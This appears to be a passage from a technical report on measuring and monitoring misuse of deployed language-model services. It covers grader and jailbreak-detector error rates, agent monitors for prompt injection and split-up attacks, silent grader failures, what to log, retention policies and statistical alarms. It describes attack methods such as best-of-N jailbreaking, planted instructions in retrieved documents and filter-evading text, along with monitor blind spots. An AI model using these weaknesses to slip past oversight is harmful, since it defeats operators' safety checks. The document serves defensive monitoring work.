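Most published tests contain far more misuse than real traffic does. In Yang, Hu and colleagues' *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), which tests 22 language models as monitors, half of the 3,010 cases are misbehavior. On a test with that balance, about 99.9% of the flags from the invented service's grader would be correct, compared with 15% in live traffic. The grader would need a specificity of about 99.98% for half of its flags in live traffic to be correct. An operator can usually raise specificity with a stricter threshold, but Yang and colleagues found that most models with fewer false alarms also missed more misbehavior.

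In November 2026, Tehabsim and colleagues showed how much detection can fall when false alarms have to be rare. They tested five detectors on four small open-weight models and 12 families of attack. Four of the detectors look for jailbreaks in a model's internal signals, and the fifth is a simple text-based one. They set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of harmless prompts from a curated collection of instructions. At these thresholds, the MTK detector flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the model. On harmless WildChat prompts, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model flagged more than 5%.

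Setting the threshold on real users' prompts brought the false alarm rate close to the target, but the detectors caught fewer attacks. With a target of 1%, no internal detector caught more than 41.6% of attacks, averaged over the 12 families. Some of the same detectors still reached as high as 96.2% on the usual summary measure, the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless prompt. That measure averages over all possible thresholds, including many that would flag too much harmless traffic to be usable.

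The study doesn't assume a particular share of attacks in the traffic. Each day, the best of these detectors would catch about 416 of the invented service's 1,000 attacks and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only 4% of its flags would be real attacks. The detectors are meant to flag attack prompts, including those the model would have refused, so these figures don't measure how well a grader recognizes violations. The models are also old, and the attackers did not adapt to the detectors.

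A detector's average catch rate can hide a family of attacks that it almost entirely misses. MTK caught 0.2% of the attacks in one family on Llama 3 at the 5% target. After the team replaced some of MTK's reference examples with ones resembling that family, it caught all of them, but its average on the other 11 families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. An operator that updates a detector or grader to catch a new exploit should therefore recheck its sensitivity to the old ones.

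In October 2026, Pramod and colleagues published a benchmark that covers agents that use tools. Its roughly 6,200 synthetic transcripts include prompt injections and attacks in which the user splits a harmful goal into innocent-looking steps. Pramod and colleagues compared 17 monitor configurations by the share of harmful transcripts each caught while flagging at most 10% of harmless ones. They chose this measure because it doesn't depend on how common misuse is.

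A monitor that read the whole conversation but judged only the agent's actions caught 94.3% of the split-up attacks and 99.7% of the injections. When the same model judged the conversation's intent instead, it did about as well on the split-up attacks but no better than chance on the injections, where even its strictest threshold flagged 63% of harmless transcripts. The action monitor's first flag on a split-up attack came between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the goal in only 43.3% of cases, mostly because it flagged too early.

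If one agent session in 1,000 were a split-up attack, the action monitor would catch about 94 attacks in 100,000 sessions and raise almost 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of its flags would be real. It could still help choose which sessions a stronger grader should read, but an operator who treated its flag rate as the misuse rate would overestimate misuse about a hundredfold.

### Freezing, versioning and relabelling

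Because such small changes in specificity matter, the operator should give the whole grader a single version number, covering the underlying model, the instructions, the policy text, the threshold, the output limit and the code that turns the model's reply into a label. The operator should store each label with the version that produced it. If any part changes, rates from before and after are not comparable until the operator has measured the difference.

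To do this, the operator keeps a random sample of old responses and relabels it with the new version of the grader. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) notes that practitioner guides already recommend rerunning a human-labelled set whenever the grader changes. With 100,000 stored responses, the grader change in the worked example would raise the number of flags from 118 to 138. People would need to read only the responses whose labels changed, about 20 if no other labels change. The sample can also help diagnose later alarms.

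A frozen grader can still become less accurate when the responses change. Lee and colleagues show that the correction stays valid when the mix of responses shifts, provided the grader's errors depend only on whether a response is really a violation. Fiedler examined what happens when that condition fails. In a test on biology questions, one grader's sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for guessing, was 0.38 for one model's answers but only 0.09 for another's. Using the same error rates for both models can then produce a confident estimate that the better model is worse. The operator should therefore recheck the grader on fresh responses after any change to the model that answers users. A new exploit could also break the condition, for example by making the model answer in an unusual format that the grader labels less accurately.

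### Missing scores and other silent failures

A grader can also stop working without any visible error. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) defines this kind of failure as one where the measurement looks the same as it would for a healthy system and no other signal reveals the problem.

Reasoning models write hidden reasoning before they answer, and it counts towards the output limit, so a low limit can leave no room for a score. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, found an example in June 2026 when asking o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro to rate the risk of 100 prompts, half of them attacks. With a limit of 16 tokens, none of the models returned a valid score, because the reasoning used up all 16. With 500 tokens, they returned 100, 100 and 99 valid scores and separated the attacks from the harmless prompts perfectly.

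Leong's software gave empty replies the maximum risk score. In an earlier screen with the same limit, 12 of 31 models had seemed to rate everything as dangerous, and Leong at first suspected that their safety training was the cause. If the software had scored empty replies as safe, it would have labelled every attack harmless.

A less extreme limit could be harder to notice. For o3, half of the harmless prompts got a valid score at 46 tokens, but it took 117 tokens for half of the attacks to get one. The attacks were also longer and ended in strings of odd characters, so it isn't clear that harmfulness caused the difference. At 80 tokens, Leong's fitted curve gives valid scores for 99.7% of harmless prompts, but only 13% of attacks got one. If the invented service's grader behaved this way, about 99.6% of all requests would get a score, so the grader would appear to be working even though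 it failed to score most attacks.

Raising the token limit doesn't always help. With a limit of at least 200 tokens, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini still returned no valid score for any of 10 attacks. Some graders also refuse to assess harmful text, which is why Mu used an uncensored model. Replies can also be unusable. Leong's software recorded one score of 1,945 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The software should record every empty, refused or out-of-range reply as "no valid label", never as a default score. The operator can retry labelling those responses with a higher limit and send any that still have no valid label to people. It should track the share without valid labels separately for live traffic and for known attacks. If 10 responses in 100,000 still have no label, the invented service's true rate could be from 20 to 30 per 100,000, even if all the other labels are right.

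A grader can also detect a problem that never reaches the operator's figures. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an assistant that takes food orders. Its automated quality gate passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but people confirmed 23 defects in them. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the grader, a language model, wrote notes about suspected faults in 125. But its form had categories only for intent, brand voice and personalization, so it filed 113 of 114 notes about faulty orders or confirmations under brand voice. The gate ignored the grader's scores anyway and failed a conversation only if the software hung or broke a fixed rule.

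As Zhang and colleagues point out, no correction can recover the true rate when the grader flags nothing. In the invented service, the formula would give −111 violations per 100,000, and software that rounds negative rates up to zero would report no violations. The operator should set an alarm for too few flags. With a specificity of 99.9%, the grader should wrongly flag about 100 of every 100,000 responses, so if it flags none in a batch of that size, it has almost certainly stopped working.

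## What to log for each response and how long to keep it

An operator can't recover a classifier score or version number that nobody recorded when the model responded, though it can relabel a stored response months later. Scores and version numbers take little space and reveal little about users. The text of a conversation is more useful but much more sensitive, so the operator needs separate rules for keeping it.

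### An example record

Suppose the publisher's crime-novel assistant runs on the invented service, and a reader gets the murderer's name by asking for the detective's letter. The service could log this record:

| Field | Invented record | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Request ID** | r-7f31 | Which log entries belong to this response? |
| **Session and turn** | s-20c8, turn 2 | What did the user ask before? |
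| **Customer and account pseudonym** | c-17, a-91be | Has this user tried the same thing in other sessions? |
| **Time** | December 1, 2026, 14:03:22 UTC | Did this happen before or after an update? |
| **Source** | Live (not shadow or test) | Does it count towards the violation rate? |
| **Prompt category** | Fiction, plot question | Are users asking for different things? |
| **Model** | Requested "latest", served 4.2 on server eu-3 | Which model answered, and where? |
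| **System prompt** | Version 56 | Which instructions applied? |
| **Classifiers** | Input version 12, output version 9 | Which filters checked it? |
| **Policy and grader** | Policy 8, grader 14 | By what rules did the response get its label? |
| **Sampling settings** | Temperature 0.7, limit 1,000 tokens | How random could the answer be? |
| **Input score and threshold** | 0.31, threshold 0.80 | How close was the request to a block? |
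| **Output score and threshold** | 0.74, threshold 0.80 | How close was the answer to a block? |
| **Filter status** | Both ran | Did an outage let the response through? |
| **Action taken** | Delivered in full | What did the user receive? |
| **Response label** | Violation | Did the response break the policy? |
| **Tools and documents** | Book search, document 412, hash 9c4e | Where did the forbidden content come from? |
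| **Latency and tokens** | 2.8 seconds, 640 in, 212 out | Was the service slow, or the answer cut short? |
| **Probability of selection** | 0.04 | How many responses does this one represent? |
| **Escalation** | Sent December 2, confirmed December 4 | Has a person checked it? |
| **Retention terms** | Standard, delete text December 31 | How long may the operator keep the text? |

A million records a day at about 2 kilobytes each add up to 2 gigabytes, so storage cost is rarely a good reason to leave out a field. The service should start each record when the request arrives and add to it after each stage, so that a crash partway through leaves an incomplete record the operator can count. Software that writes the record only at the end would lose many of the requests that went wrong.

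The prompt and response belong in a separate store, linked by the request ID, so the operator can delete them on schedule and most analysts never need access to them. Labels also need their own table. When a new version of the grader relabels a response, the software should add a row and keep the old label.

The account pseudonym should be a keyed hash, a code computed from the account name and a secret key. An account gets the same code every time the same key is used, but nobody can work out the code for a given name without the key. An ordinary hash is not enough, because anyone with a list of email addresses could hash them all and look for matches. Changing the key every month limits how much someone who steals the logs could learn about one person, but it prevents the operator from following an attacker from one month to the next.

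Retention terms should apply to each request, not just to each customer. Under Anthropic's *API and data retention* terms, a customer with zero data retention can still use features that require storage, such as code execution. The service doesn't necessarily block these requests, and it keeps their data for the feature's own retention period.

### Diagnoses that fail without these fields

Failing to log each response's probability of selection can cause the largest errors. In the earlier example of stratified sampling, 45 of 5,000 labelled responses were violations. An analyst who didn't know that the sample favored high-scoring responses would report 900 violations per 100,000 instead of 18. The source field prevents the similar mistake of counting the operator's own test prompts as real attacks.

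Logging versions lets the operator link a change in the violation rate to a change in the system. Customers often request a model by a general name such as "latest", and the provider can point that name at a new model at any time. Suppose this happens at noon and the violation rate rises from 20 to 40 per 100,000. The day's average is 30, the same as if extra attacks had kept the rate at 30 all day. An operator that logs only the requested name can't tell from the day's total which of these happened, but one that logs the served version can compare the two models. Sampling settings matter for a similar reason, since a customer who raises the temperature may get less predictable answers.

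Raw scores show how close the system came to a different decision. If the operator is considering lowering the output threshold from 0.80 to 0.70, it can count the past responses that scored between the two, including the one in the example. A log of verdicts alone would not allow this count, and it would hide a cluster of scores just below the threshold, which could mean that someone is adjusting prompts until they pass. The filter's status needs its own field because, in services such as Microsoft's, a request can complete unfiltered with an ordinary success code. If the software recorded the missing scores as zero, a filter outage would look like unusually harmless traffic.

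The operator needs session and account identifiers to tell one persistent attacker from a hundred curious users, and the prompt category to check whether violations rose because more users asked about a risky subject. Latency and token counts can reveal an overloaded filter or truncated answers. Escalation dates help keep the operator from mistaking a review backlog for an improvement. If reviewers take up to two weeks to confirm violations, the number confirmed for the past week will always be too low.

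Some attacks leave evidence that a basic record omits. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, match 14 threat categories to the evidence that could reveal each. For instructions planted in retrieved documents, they recommend logging each document's identifier, rank, source and age, and a hash of the passage the model read. A changed hash shows that someone has edited the passage. If the same document keeps appearing before violations in unrelated sessions, it may be the cause.

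To detect text written to get past filters, Zhang and colleagues suggest counting invisible characters and comparing the number of tokens with the number of characters, because disguised words often break into many small tokens. For tool results, they suggest logging unexpected fields and oversized text. Their work is a position paper, so operators should check how many false alarms each signal raises on their own traffic. Many of these signals are simple numbers that operators can calculate before deleting the text and keep afterward.

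### Standard field names

OpenTelemetry is an open-source standard for exporting logs, measurements and traces from software. Its conventions for generative AI give common names to many of these fields, including the conversation, provider, sampling settings and token counts, with separate fields for the model requested and the model that answered. Recording prompts and responses is optional. A grader's score and label can go in a separate evaluation event.

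The versions of the conventions published in 2025 were still marked as in development, and the maintainers had already renamed some fields, including the one for the provider. The operator should therefore record which version it uses. Otherwise, a search by the new field name will silently miss data logged under the old one. Those versions also had no standard fields for a filter's threshold, the policy version or the probability of selection, so the operator had to add its own.

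Exporting records makes deletion harder. Anthropic offers a beta feature that sends OpenTelemetry data to a service the customer chooses, which holds the data under its own retention and access rules. Deleting the original leaves that copy in place, so an operator needs a list of every service that receives its logs.

### Attacks that no single request reveals

The main security argument for keeping conversations is that some attacks look harmless one request at a time. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* gives an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. In one conversation, someone asks about a weakness in a company's software. In another, they ask about remote access or what security tools can detect. Each conversation could be ordinary research, but together they may point to a planned attack.

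Other attackers send hundreds of slight variations of one request in the hope that one will work, a method that Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes as best-of-N jailbreaking. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) mentions a larger operation, from Anthropic's September threat report, that targeted about 50 organizations. In that operation, an AI agent passed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

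A short calculation shows how much memory can add. Suppose one account in 1,000 belongs to an attacker. Suppose also that a moderately high classifier score, too low to block, occurs on 40% of an attacker's requests and 2% of everyone else's. One such score multiplies the odds of an attack by 0.40/0.02, or 20, which raises them only to about 1 in 50. Each lower score multiplies the odds by 0.60/0.98, or about 0.61. If three of an account's first five requests get a moderately high score, the odds become

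(1/999) × 20³ × 0.61² ≈ 3,

or 3 to 1 that the account belongs to an attacker. A system that deletes everything after each request can't make this calculation, but one that keeps only scores and account pseudonyms can.

The calculation assumes that an ordinary user's scores are independent, which is too optimistic. Security researchers and thriller writers may get moderately high scores all day. Suppose that one ordinary account in 20 gets such scores on 40% of its requests and the others never do, which gives the same average of 2%. The pattern then fits 50 ordinary accounts for every attacker. Scores alone can't separate the attackers from the ordinary users, so a person or a model has to look at what each user asked for. Houze's example also depends on content, because the two conversations are linked by the company they concern.

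When an attacker opens a new account for every attempt, the operator can't use account pseudonyms to link the requests. The operator has to link them by wording or subject instead, using the text or data derived from it.

The retention period also has to be longer than the time it takes to notice an attack. Suppose a new exploit causes 10 violations a day in the invented service, and the operator labels a random 5,000 responses a day. The chance that 30 days of samples contain none of these violations is 0.995³⁰⁰, or about 22%. If that happens and the operator deletes text after 30 days, the text of the first attacks will be gone before anyone knows to look for it. Sampling by classifier score can find the exploit sooner, but only if the classifier detects it.

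### What to keep instead of full text

An operator that can't keep conversations can still calculate substitute data from each one before deleting it. Most of these substitutes can help detect attacks, but none can be used for replay, and they are little better for relabelling.

| Kept | Still possible | Lost |
|---|---|---|
| **Scores, labels and counts** | Tracking rates, testing new thresholds, spotting persistent accounts | Replay, and any label under a new policy or grader |
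| **Fingerprints** | Finding copies and near-copies of a known prompt | Replay, relabelling, and finding paraphrases |
| **Embeddings** | Finding requests with similar meaning, and rough sorting into new categories | Replay and reliable relabelling |
| **Summaries of groups** | Seeing what users ask for and how that changes | Replay, relabelling, and tracing one request |

The simplest fingerprint is a hash of the whole text. It suits retrieved documents, where any edit matters, but it is nearly useless against best-of-N attacks because changing one letter produces an unrelated code. A technique called MinHash can find near-copies. The software splits each text into overlapping runs of a few words and applies, say, 128 different hash functions to every run. It keeps only the smallest result from each function. For any one function, the chance that two texts have the same smallest result is

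*J* = (runs found in both texts) / (runs found in either text).

The share of matches among the 128 results therefore estimates *J*, with a standard error of √(*J*(1 − *J*)/128). When *J* is 0.8, the standard error is about 0.035, so the estimate is accurate enough to group slight variations of one prompt. A paraphrase or translation shares few word sequences with the original, so this method will usually miss it.

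Fingerprints are not completely private, because someone who guesses a text can compute its fingerprint and check for a match. Computing fingerprints with a secret key prevents this unless the person has the key. Even under zero data retention, Anthropic briefly keeps one type of fingerprint, made of hashes and estimated token counts, for a feature that helps customers diagnose caching problems.

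An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, computed by a model so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The operator can use it to find paraphrases of a known attack or to measure how far a request lies from ordinary traffic. But an attacker may be able to recover some of the original text from it, so the operator should protect embeddings almost as carefully as text. Zhang and colleagues' list of threats includes attackers who reconstruct data from exposed embeddings. Embeddings from different models are also not directly comparable, so old ones become much less useful if the operator changes the embedding model and no longer has the text to recompute them.

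Group summaries remove the most individual detail. In Anthropic's Clio, introduced in 2024, a model summarizes each conversation without personal details. The software then groups similar summaries, and a model gives each group a title and description. Analysts see the groups instead of the conversations, and the software hides any group with too few users. Anthropic has used Clio to find a network of accounts producing spam for search engines, although no single conversation looked like a violation. The minimum group size is a serious drawback for monitoring new exploits, because analysts won't see a group of ten accounts sharing an exploit if the minimum is higher than ten.

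When the grader changes, the operator needs old responses to relabel, and no substitute for their full text will work. It should therefore keep the full text of a small random sample where its contracts allow. Keeping 0.35% of the invented service's responses for 30 days would give a rolling sample of about 105,000. If the operator also wants to compare graders a year apart, it needs a smaller set from users who have agreed to longer storage.

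Such a sample can't represent customers with zero data retention. Suppose they send 30% of requests and their violation rate is 40 per 100,000, compared with 20 for everyone else. The overall rate would be 26, but the operator would measure 20. The operator could run an automatic grader before deleting the text and keep a count of its labels, but nobody could check those labels against the text afterwards.

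### Stored conversations as a security risk

A log of 30 days of the invented service's traffic would hold 30 million responses. Some of the prompts would contain passwords, medical details or unpublished source code. The log would also hold about 6,000 violations, each a forbidden answer stored with the prompt that produced it. If the labels marking the violations were in the same database, a thief could find them with one search.

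Hashemi Natanzi and Tang count insiders with access to logs, prompts and deployment settings as one type of attacker. An insider could steal data, abuse the logging system or make unsafe changes to the policy. The defenses they list include access controls, audit logs, approval procedures and separation of duties, which prevents any one person from both making a change and erasing the evidence of it. In the invented service, the people who manage encryption keys should not also read flagged conversations.

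Encrypting each day's text with its own key is worthwhile because destroying that key on the deletion date makes every copy unreadable, including forgotten backups. A hash of the previous entry is also worth adding to each log entry. Altering or removing an entry then causes a mismatch, which reveals the tampering provided that someone keeps recent hashes where the attacker can't reach them.

Stored prompts can also contain prompt injections aimed at the tools that later read them, such as a grader or an analyst's assistant. These tools should have access only to what they need, and they should not be able to change labels or delete records.

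### Anthropic's 30-day rule and customers' objections

Since June 9, 2026, Anthropic has required 30-day retention of prompts and responses for its most capable models, including for customers who had zero data retention. The company says it must analyze requests together to detect patterns such as best-of-N attacks, espionage and extortion campaigns. The rule began with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and now also covers versions 5.1 and 5.2 of both. On Amazon's and Google's cloud services, the text stays with the cloud provider.

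By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored text. A small group of approved reviewers can get access in controlled circumstances, for example after an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log records every access. Anthropic automatically deletes the text after 30 days unless its systems have flagged the conversation or the law requires it to keep the text. It may keep flagged conversations for up to two years, even under zero data retention.

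Thirty days is not an unusual retention period. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, reproduces a clause that lets OpenAI keep API inputs and outputs for the same period by default. But under Anthropic's rule, customers lost the ability to opt out. Axios quotes Anthropic's prediction that the rule would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention". The company also saw a risk to its business if competitors did not follow.

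Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that companies objected to Anthropic holding their data because they would have to notify their own customers, change contracts and audit another supplier. Many also had rules that barred outside reviewers from reading certain material, such as privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports. Anthropic says the companies generally accepted the security argument, but its account comes from discussions with customers who were helping to design an alternative, so it may underrepresent those who rejected the argument.

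### Monitoring text that the provider's staff cannot read

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), published on August 19, previewed a different approach called Private Safety Processing. The text stays on infrastructure the customer controls, or on OpenAI's infrastructure with encryption keys the customer controls. Automated systems look for patterns across related requests. If they raise an alert, OpenAI receives only its category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. The customer gets the full alert and can choose to share text with OpenAI, for example in an appeal. The one exception is images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, which OpenAI keeps for manual review because the law requires it to report them.

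OpenAI planned to begin the rollout and publish a technical white paper in September. Its developer documentation now refers to that paper. Under the same documentation, OpenAI may make a model ineligible for zero data retention for specific customers, after written notice. It would then keep those customers' text in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure, with no human review unless the law requires it.

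Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards shortly after OpenAI's preview and launched a public beta in November. The customer stores prompts and responses in its own cloud account, under its own keys, and automated systems analyze a rolling window of them. Pogorelec reports that when the systems detect a possible threat, they create a "Safety Case" that contains no prompts or responses. The customer's security team retrieves it and investigates. On Amazon Bedrock and in deployments that Google manages, the cloud provider runs the monitoring, so the data never leaves the provider's environment.

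| | Anthropic's 30-day retention | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who stores the text** | Anthropic or the cloud provider | The customer | The customer, or OpenAI under the customer's keys |
| **Can the provider's staff read it?** | Approved reviewers, under controls | No | No, except for some flagged images |
| **Who investigates an alert** | Anthropic | The customer | The customer, while OpenAI sees its category and severity |

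Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research said in August that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to keep the case material and the provider to keep the alert (CBINEWS, *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用*, 2026). Anthropic has since moved much closer to OpenAI's position for eligible businesses. It had commercial reasons to do so, because businesses provide most of its revenue, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*, which cites CNBC.

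Gogia also said that no system can detect behavior over time without storing something, and that zero data retention moves the work of investigating to the customer. Both points still hold. In either design the text still exists, so "zero retention" means the provider keeps no copy it can read. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that security teams at regulated firms now have to staff the alert queue.

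That could be a lot of work. If a customer sent 1% of the invented service's requests, and the alerts were as unreliable as the flags from the service's grader, the customer would get about 12 alerts a day, about two of them real. Alerts about serious misuse across many requests should be much rarer, but neither company's announcement gives a detection rate or a false alarm rate.

Leaving the investigation to the customer works well when an outsider has stolen the customer's credentials, because the customer wants to stop the attack, but it works badly if the customer is the attacker or doesn't read its alerts. OpenAI's design partly addresses this, since the company sees the type and severity of each alert and can suspend an account. It would still have to decide whether to suspend the account without reading the text, so a mistaken alert could cut off a harmless customer. An attacker who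 takes over the customer's cloud account could also delete or alter the records, and the announcements don't explain how the automated systems would detect this.

Under the new arrangements, Anthropic doesn't charge customers for its safeguards, but the cloud provider charges them for storing and moving data. Customers using the new form of zero data retention also can't start new batch jobs or run sessions of Anthropic's hosted agent service. Keeping the data in the customer's own account can reduce the number of outside companies that handle it, but according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, zero data retention doesn't satisfy every rule on data protection or sovereignty.

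Neither system was designed to measure the violation rate. The provider could use an automated grader to label the stored text and return only counts. But most of the flags could be wrong, as in the invented service, and the provider's staff could not check them. The provider would need customers to review a random sample of flags and report how many they confirm.

### Logging duties in the EU

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems operate. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants or judge whether someone can repay a loan. Article 19 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, the organizations that use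 the system. Other EU or national laws, especially on data protection, can change this period.

Using a powerful model doesn't by itself make a general chat service high-risk. But if a recruitment company builds a tool for ranking applicants on the invented service, the company is the provider of a high-risk system, and the employers that use it are deployers. Each must keep the logs it controls for six months. The invented service deletes its text after 30 days or keeps none, so the recruitment company needs its own logs. Article 12 doesn't expressly require full prompts and responses for a tool like this, so a record of versions, scores, actions and times may cover much of what the article requires.

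The Act as adopted in 2024 applied these duties to listed uses such as recruitment from August 2, 2026, and to AI in certain regulated products from August 2, 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. A company should check its date in the current consolidated text of the Act, because many published summaries still give the original dates.

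Article 55 separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to track, document and report serious incidents. This duty has applied to new models since August 2, 2025. The article sets no log format or retention period, but a developer without usable records would struggle to say when an incident began or how many users it affected.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation also limits how long an operator may keep logs, because it lets the operator keep personal data only for as long as its purpose requires. Log records under a pseudonym still count as personal data while the operator holds the key that links them to people, so these records need a deletion date, as the text does. One reasonable choice is to delete the text after 30 days, destroy the key after six months, and keep only daily counts after that.

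## Detecting that a rate has changed

The daily number of violations rises and falls by chance, so the operator needs a rule for deciding when a rise is large enough to investigate. A stricter rule raises fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect real changes. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats the problem as online change-point detection, which statisticians have studied since the 1950s.

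### Why a fixed threshold gives false alarms

A common rule is to raise an alarm when a result would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. This is reasonable for a single experiment, but an operator who applies it every day to an unchanged system will get about 18 false alarms a year. The chance of at least one false alarm in the first 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%.

In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) repeated a test at the 5% significance level each time a new grader score arrived. The test gave a false alarm in 75% of the streams in which nothing changed. When Li introduced a change, 16 of the 60 alarms came before the change.

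A better way to set a limit is by the average number of days before an alarm, which statisticians call the *average run length*. It should be long when the system is unchanged and short after a real change.

### Control charts

A control chart plots each day's count against limits calculated from a stable period:

limits = *μ*₀ ± *L* × *σ*,

where *μ*₀ is the normal average, *σ* is the standard deviation and *L* is usually 3.

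Suppose the invented service also has a fixed panel of 500 plainly worded forbidden requests. It sends each one once a day, and 1% of the answers, or 5 a day, are violations. The standard deviation is √(500 × 0.01 × 0.99), or 2.2, so the upper limit is 11.7 and the operator raises an alarm at 12 or more violations. If the system hasn't changed, the chance of reaching 12 on any one day is 0.52%, so a false alarm occurs about once in 190 days. If the violation rate doubles to 2%, the daily chance rises to 30%, and the alarm comes after 3.3 days on average. If the rate rises only to 1.5%, the average delay is 13 days.

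The lower limit would be below zero, so this chart can't detect an improvement or a grader that has stopped working. A day without violations should happen by chance about once in 150 days, but two in a row only about once in 60 years. Two such days in a row are therefore a good reason to check the grader.

Some operators add further rules, such as an alarm after a long run of days above the average. According to *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter on quality control, such rules detect small changes sooner but make false alarms much more frequent.

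### Cumulative sums

A control chart ignores everything before today. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up small excesses over many days:

*S*_today = max(0, *S*_yesterday + *x* − *k*).

Here *x* is today's count and *k* is a reference value between the normal average and the higher average the operator wants to detect. On a normal day *x* is usually below *k*, so the sum falls back towards zero. After a rise *x* is usually above *k*, so the sum climbs until it reaches a limit *h* and triggers an alarm.

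For counts, R Documentation's *pois.cusum.crit.L0L1* gives the reference value as

*k* = (*μ*₁ − *μ*₀) / (ln *μ*₁ − ln *μ*₀),

where *μ*₁ is the higher average. To detect a rise from 5 violations a day to 7.5, *k* should be 2.5 / ln 1.5, or about 6.2. The operator can round this to 6 and set *h* to 10. Here is how the sum might develop if the rate rose on day 4:

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
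|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Violations** | 4 | 7 | 5 | 8 | 9 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| **Cumulative sum** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 11 |

The alarm comes on day 9, although no single day came close to 12 violations. The change probably began after day 3, when the sum was last at zero. The average over the six days since then is *k* plus the sum divided by the number of days, or 6 + 11/6 ≈ 7.8 violations a day. This estimate of the new rate tends to be a little high because the alarm comes after a run of high counts.

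To calculate the average delays, the operator can treat the sum as a Markov chain, a process whose next value depends only on its current one. Knoth, in *pois.cusum.arl*, uses this method in a free software package. For the panel, it gives the following averages, assuming that the sum is at zero when the change occurs:

| Violation rate on the panel | Days to an alarm, limit of 12 | Days to an alarm, cumulative sum |
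|---|---|---|
| **1% (no change)** | 192 | 220 |
| **1.5%** | 13 | 7 |
| **2%** | 3.3 | 3.1 |

The cumulative sum therefore detects the smaller rise in about half the time, with slightly fewer false alarms. For normally distributed measurements, the textbook chapter gives an average delay of 10.4 checks for a cumulative sum and 43.9 for a control chart after a shift of one standard deviation. The control chart is faster for large shifts, averaging 2.0 checks against 2.6 after a shift of three standard deviations. Many operators in manufacturing run both.

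After repairing a fault, the operator can restart the sum at *h*/2 instead of zero, so that the alarm comes sooner if the repair has failed. In the textbook's example, this head start cuts the delay from 10.4 checks to 6.4, while the average time between false alarms falls only from 465 checks to 430.

### How noisy the counts really are

These calculations assume that every prompt in the panel has the same 1% chance of success. In practice a few prompts usually cause most of the violations, and repeating the same prompts every day then gives steadier counts than the binomial formula predicts. If prompt *i* succeeds with probability *p*ᵢ, the variance of the daily count is

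Σ *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ),

which is largest when all the probabilities are equal. Suppose that ten prompts each succeed half the time and the other 490 never do. The average is still 5 violations a day, but the standard deviation is 1.6 instead of 2.2, and an unchanged system can't produce more than 10. The operator could lower the limit from 12 to 10, get a false alarm only about once in 1,000 days, and still detect a doubling in about two days. Differences between servers or unstable grading can push the noise the other way, so the limits should come from the panel's calibration runs.

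A uniform sample of live traffic is much less sensitive than the panel. In the invented service, 5,000 random responses a day contain one violation on average, and a doubling raises that only to two. An alarm set at 5 or more violations a day goes off falsely about once in 270 days, but takes 19 days on average to detect the doubling. A cumulative sum with *k* = 1.5 and *h* = 5 has about the same false alarm rate and takes about 9 days, in which time the service produces about 1,800 extra violations. The panel detects a doubling in three days with a tenth of the labels, though it can't detect a change in what users send.

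Sampling by classifier score helps if the classifier recognizes the new violations. In the earlier example, 2,500 labels from the top-scoring 1% of requests contained 45 violations on average. A rise to 90 would be almost seven standard deviations, so the operator would notice it on the first day. If a new exploit gets low scores, the operator still has to wait for the uniform sample to show the rise.

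### A test that stays valid at every check

With a long enough wait, a control chart or a cumulative sum will always give a false alarm. Some tests can limit the chance of *ever* giving one, however often the operator checks. They work like a series of bets. The operator starts with an imaginary 1 dollar and bets each day that the violation rate has risen from *p*₀ to *p*₁. If *x* of the day's *n* answers are violations, the operator multiplies its wealth by

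(*p*₁/*p*₀)ˣ × ((1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₀))ⁿ⁻ˣ.

For the panel, with *p*₀ = 1% and *p*₁ = 1.5%, a normal day with 5 violations multiplies the wealth by 0.62, and a day with 10 multiplies it by 4.8. If the rate is still 1%, the multiplier averages exactly 1, so no strategy can make money in the long run. By Ville's inequality, the chance of the wealth ever reaching 1/*α* is then at most *α*. If the operator raises an alarm at 20 dollars, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5% over the whole life of the test.

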